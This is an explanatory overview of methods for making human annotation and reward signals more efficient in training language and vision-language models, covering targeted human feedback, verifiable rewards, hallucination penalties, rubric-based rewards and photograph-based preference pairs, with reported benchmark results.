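If a model labels most answers correctly, annotators who check a random sample of its labels spend most of their time on labels that were already right. A developer can get more from the same budget by having annotators check the labels that are probably wrong, or by training the model on questions whose answers are easy to check.

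### Finding the labels that need a person

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let an AI model label everything and send people only the comparisons it probably got wrong. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works on text:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. For each pair, the method takes the score of the answer GPT-4o preferred and subtracts the score of the one it rejected. It then ranks the pairs by this margin.
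4. If the margin is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the next pairs in the ranking, where the margin is still low.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with higher margins. The process then starts again from the new scores.

This works because a reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but once chooses a summary that gets the ending wrong. The reward model will probably score the other summary higher, and the low margin exposes the mistake. A mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently is harder to find, because the reward model learns it as if it were a preference, so people also check a sample of high-margin pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. That is enough to notice that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but probably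 not a narrower bias.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 comparisons between assistant answers, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, which has 93,000 comparisons between summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. At LLaVA-RLHF's price of 30 cents per comparison, labeling 6% of HH-RLHF would cost about $2,900, and labeling all of it would cost about $48,000.

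The team also used the labels for DPO and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the tuned model's answers better than those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

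The human labels were essential. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds without them raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%. Accuracy also reached only 75.8% when the team used human labels but neither repeated them nor left out the doubtful AI labels.

However, Xu and colleagues collected no new labels for these experiments. They simulated the annotators with the datasets' existing labels, after changing many of them. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The reversals improved DPO's results, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. But they also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn, which favours a method that uses a reward model to find errors. Real annotators would be less consistent,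 so 6–7% is probably optimistic.

### Selecting labels for images

The closest multimodal counterpart is *ACT as Human* (2025). A model labels the data, and the method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. People then review a sample chosen using those estimates, up to a fixed budget. The labels come from a finite list of options, so this is an easier problem than comparing two long descriptions.

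*CropReward* (2026) describes a more cautious way to label 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs. Five AI judges vote on each pair, but people give every final label without seeing the votes. Two annotators label a pair if the judges are unanimous, four if one choice has a clear lead, and six if the top two choices are within one vote of each other. This takes fewer human judgments than having six people label every pair, but it still requires at least 213,990 from a pool of twenty graduate students.

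There is some evidence that AI judges can identify which pairs of responses need more human raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that, for both text and audio, human raters agreed more with one another when AI ratings clearly separated the two responses.

Developers disagree about which pairs people should label. RLTHF selects difficult ones. The text-only project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) instead prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs that an annotator couldn't decide, because many pairs in its data were extremely ambiguous. These approaches are compatible if the best pairs to label are ones that an AI model gets wrong but a person can settle, such as two answers about the time shown on a clock.

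A developer can also get more training out of existing labels. PrefMind, the writer-and-critic method by Zou and colleagues, uses 39,369 labelled pairs. The writer and critic discuss which answer in a pair is better, and each is rewarded if its verdict matches the human label. If both end up right, the writer produces an improved version of the preferred answer, and the critic compares it with the original. One label therefore supports several training steps, but no human checks the critic's verdict on the new answer.

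### Answers that a program can check

Some questions don't need a labeler at all. If a photograph shows seven boats and the prompt asks how many there are, a program can compare the model's answer with the number seven. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *HopChain* (2026) defines the reward for a vision-language model's answer $o$ and the known answer $a$ as

$$R(o,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is equivalent to } a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

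*VisPlay* (2025) lists mathematics, multiple-choice questions and code as tasks where this works well. GRPO turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage over the other answers to the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.73, which makes it more likely, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

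The known answers are still an outside resource, but developers can reuse them. Unlike a preference label, the number of boats in a photograph can be used to check any answer from any model. Known answers are also easy to get in some areas. For example, a developer who draws a chart from a table already knows every value in it.

### Effects on hallucination

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding correct answers reduces hallucination. They built a dataset of 2,728 items, most of which contain a false claim about an image. The tasks include judging whether a claim is true, answering short questions and correcting errors.

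Five volunteers judged each source item within 20 seconds. A false claim counts as obvious if at least four of them judged it correctly. One example is the claim that a cloudy sky is clear. A false claim counts as elusive if at most two judged it correctly, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. One elusive claim describes a boat as wooden when its material is hard to make out.

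The team trained three models with DAPO, a method similar to GRPO, and rewarded only correct answers.

| Model | Obvious false claims, before | After | Elusive false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 76.6% | 27.9% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0% | 82.6% | 37.9% | 58.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4% | 80.6% | 32.7% | 56.8% |

The figures measure accuracy on test items from the same dataset. A simple reward for correctness can therefore greatly reduce this kind of hallucination in models from 2025. But it removed about half of the errors on obvious claims and only 23% to 36% of those on elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors were ones that people would miss.

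The models may also have become too likely to treat items as containing false claims. If the test set has the same mix of items as the whole dataset, the overall scores imply that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on items without a false claim fell from about 90% to 82%. The implied drops for the other two models are smaller.

To put more weight on elusive errors, Pang and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong answer from zero to

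$$-k\,(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the share of volunteers who judged the claim correctly and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $k = 1$, a mistake on a claim that two of five people got right costs 0.6, while a mistake on one that everybody got right costs nothing extra. Training raises $k$ when errors on difficult claims exceed a chosen limit and lowers it when they don't. Accuracy on elusive claims rose by a further 6 to 10 points.

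Like known answers, the volunteers' judgments can be reused. People rated each claim once, and training can apply that rating to every answer the model writes about that claim.

In a separate test, ten people looked for errors in image descriptions by LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. They detected 70% of the original model's hallucinations. The team reports that the participants detected more, and faster, after the model was trained with the modified reward.

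### Why descriptions and safety are harder

A program can check a description only if someone has listed what it should contain. There are many good ways to describe a kitchen, so a description that differs from the reference may still be correct.

Checking only the final answer also leaves the rest of the text unsupervised. Suppose a picture shows three military planes and a model writes "There are three planes, including a Boeing 747." A program that checks only for the number three gives this answer full marks. Lucky guesses also earn full marks, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

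Safety questions often have no fixed answer to check a response against. Whether a model should explain how to mix two chemicals depends on the chemicals, the stated purpose and what the image shows. A program could detect refusals, but rewarding every refusal would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

### Criteria for each prompt

Rubrics extend checking to answers that are partly right. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a judge model marks an answer against each of them. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, use rubrics to build preference pairs. Their method, rDPO, has five steps:

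1. Several frontier models each write a rubric for an image and question. If the source dataset has trustworthy human answers, the models base the rubric on them.
2. A model merges the rubrics and keeps the criteria that most of them share. Each criterion has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3, and is either essential or additional.
3. The model in training writes 32 answers.
4. A judge gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. It does this three times, and the method keeps the median.
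5. The method forms pairs whose preferred answer meets nearly all the essential criteria and whose rejected answer clearly fails at least one or partly fails at least two. The total scores must also differ by a minimum amount.

An answer's total score is $\sum_k w_k s_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is the mark. In one example from the paper, the question is how many planes are visible. Giving the correct number is an essential criterion with a weight of 3, and naming each of the three aircraft is a separate additional criterion with a weight of 1. The answer "Three planes are visible" scores 3, and an answer that also names all three scores 6. The two answers don't form a preference pair, because the short one meets the only essential criterion. This stops the model from learning that a correct short answer is bad.

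The developers trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, on pairs from rDPO and on pairs chosen by outcome alone. Both sets used the model's own answers.

| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | AI2D (diagrams) | ChartQA (charts) | M3CoT (reasoning) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

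On-policy answers were therefore not enough to make DPO work. Choosing answers by outcome may have done harm because it accepts an answer that misreads a chart but reaches the right result. On-policy answers still seem to matter for newer models. When the team trained the same model on answers collected for another model family, ordinary DPO converged slowly. Adding a supervised step beforehand made training more stable, as OPA-DPO's developers found with LLaVA-1.5.

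Rubrics improved on the original model by a modest 1.6 points. On the developers' own broader benchmark, the score rose from 59.5 to 61.0. The paper emphasizes a gain of 8.65 points there, but the baseline for that figure is the original model instructed to be concise, which lowered its score to 52.4. None of these benchmarks is a standard hallucination test.

Rubrics also raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy as a judge from 71.7% to 74.8%, averaged over five sets of preference pairs, which is almost the same as GPT-5.4's 74.9%. But a rubric contains reference answers, so some of that accuracy comes from whatever wrote them. The judge still makes mistakes. In another example, two answers fail to mention that a door on the left is closed, but the judge gives one 0 and the other 0.5 on that criterion.

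rDPO therefore moves the dependence on frontier models to an earlier stage. Those models write about 300,000 rubrics once, and developers can reuse them for any model they want to train, with an open model as the judge. This avoids paying for a frontier model's verdict on every new answer, but a mistake in a rubric affects every answer that the judge marks with it.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use rubrics directly as a reward, without preference pairs. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 353,000 criteria for 50,248 questions, roughly seven each, on whether an answer is faithful to the image, reasons consistently and follows the instructions. The reward combines them with a check of the final answer:

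$$R = \alpha R_{\mathrm{ans}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\mathrm{rub}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $R_{\mathrm{rub}}$ is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a correct answer meets two-thirds of the criteria by weight, the reward is 0.83 instead of 1. Some criteria describe typical hallucinations, and an answer that contains one of these hallucinations loses both parts of the reward.

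The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, compares the answer with the text of each criterion but doesn't receive the image, so it can't detect whether Gemini misread the image. Where possible, the judge also identifies the sentence that decided its verdict on a criterion, and training applies that criterion's reward only to the text up to the end of that sentence.

Tian and colleagues report that this improved Qwen3-VL-8B more than rewarding the final answer alone did, especially on questions that require knowledge or close reading of the image. Their training questions cover charts, documents, mathematics and counting, so the results provide little evidence about safety.

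### Photographs as a reference

For models that produce images, a real photograph can serve as the preferred answer. Chen, Deng and colleagues (*When Preference Labels Fall Short*, 2026) point out that human labels usually compare two generated images, and even the better one may have visible flaws. They had a weak image generator redraw the most noticeable part of professional photographs, then treated each original as the preferred image and its altered copy as the rejected one.

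Training first moved the generator's output closer to the photographs, then applied DPO to the pairs. DPO alone helped much less, probably because the photographs were too different from what the model would produce. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore and HPSv3 predict human preference, and DeQA rates image quality.

| Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
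| None (original model) | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 pairs made from photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pairs made from popular AI-generated images | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

So using 512 pairs worked as well as or better than using 851,000 human labels on these measures. A newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, also improved, and 18 participants in a user study preferred its images to those of the comparison models.

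The method still relies on human taste, and Chen and colleagues write that it "does not replace human judgment". The photographs came from photography platforms, and a filter had already selected them for their appearance. The team then chose the 512 pairs with PickScore, which was trained on human preferences and is also one of the tests. Images popular with users of an AI art site worked even better than photographs, which suggests that careful selection matters more than whether an image is real.

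### The signals developers combine

Large developers use several of these signals together. Qwen3-VL's developers, for example, used fixed rules, judge models and stronger teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of open models released up to May 2026, treats reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as separate training stages, alongside supervised tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal.

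Developers also reward qualities other than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and answer length, citing 2026 work from Microsoft and Xiaomi. A program can easily measure length, but style usually needs a judge.

rDPO's developers have since combined programs and judges within a single answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide a rubric into criteria that a program can check and criteria that it can't. For the first kind, a language model only extracts the relevant part of the answer, such as a number, and a program compares it with the reference. A judge model marks the rest. Across 15 benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score by 4.7 points over the original model and did better than rewarding final answers alone.
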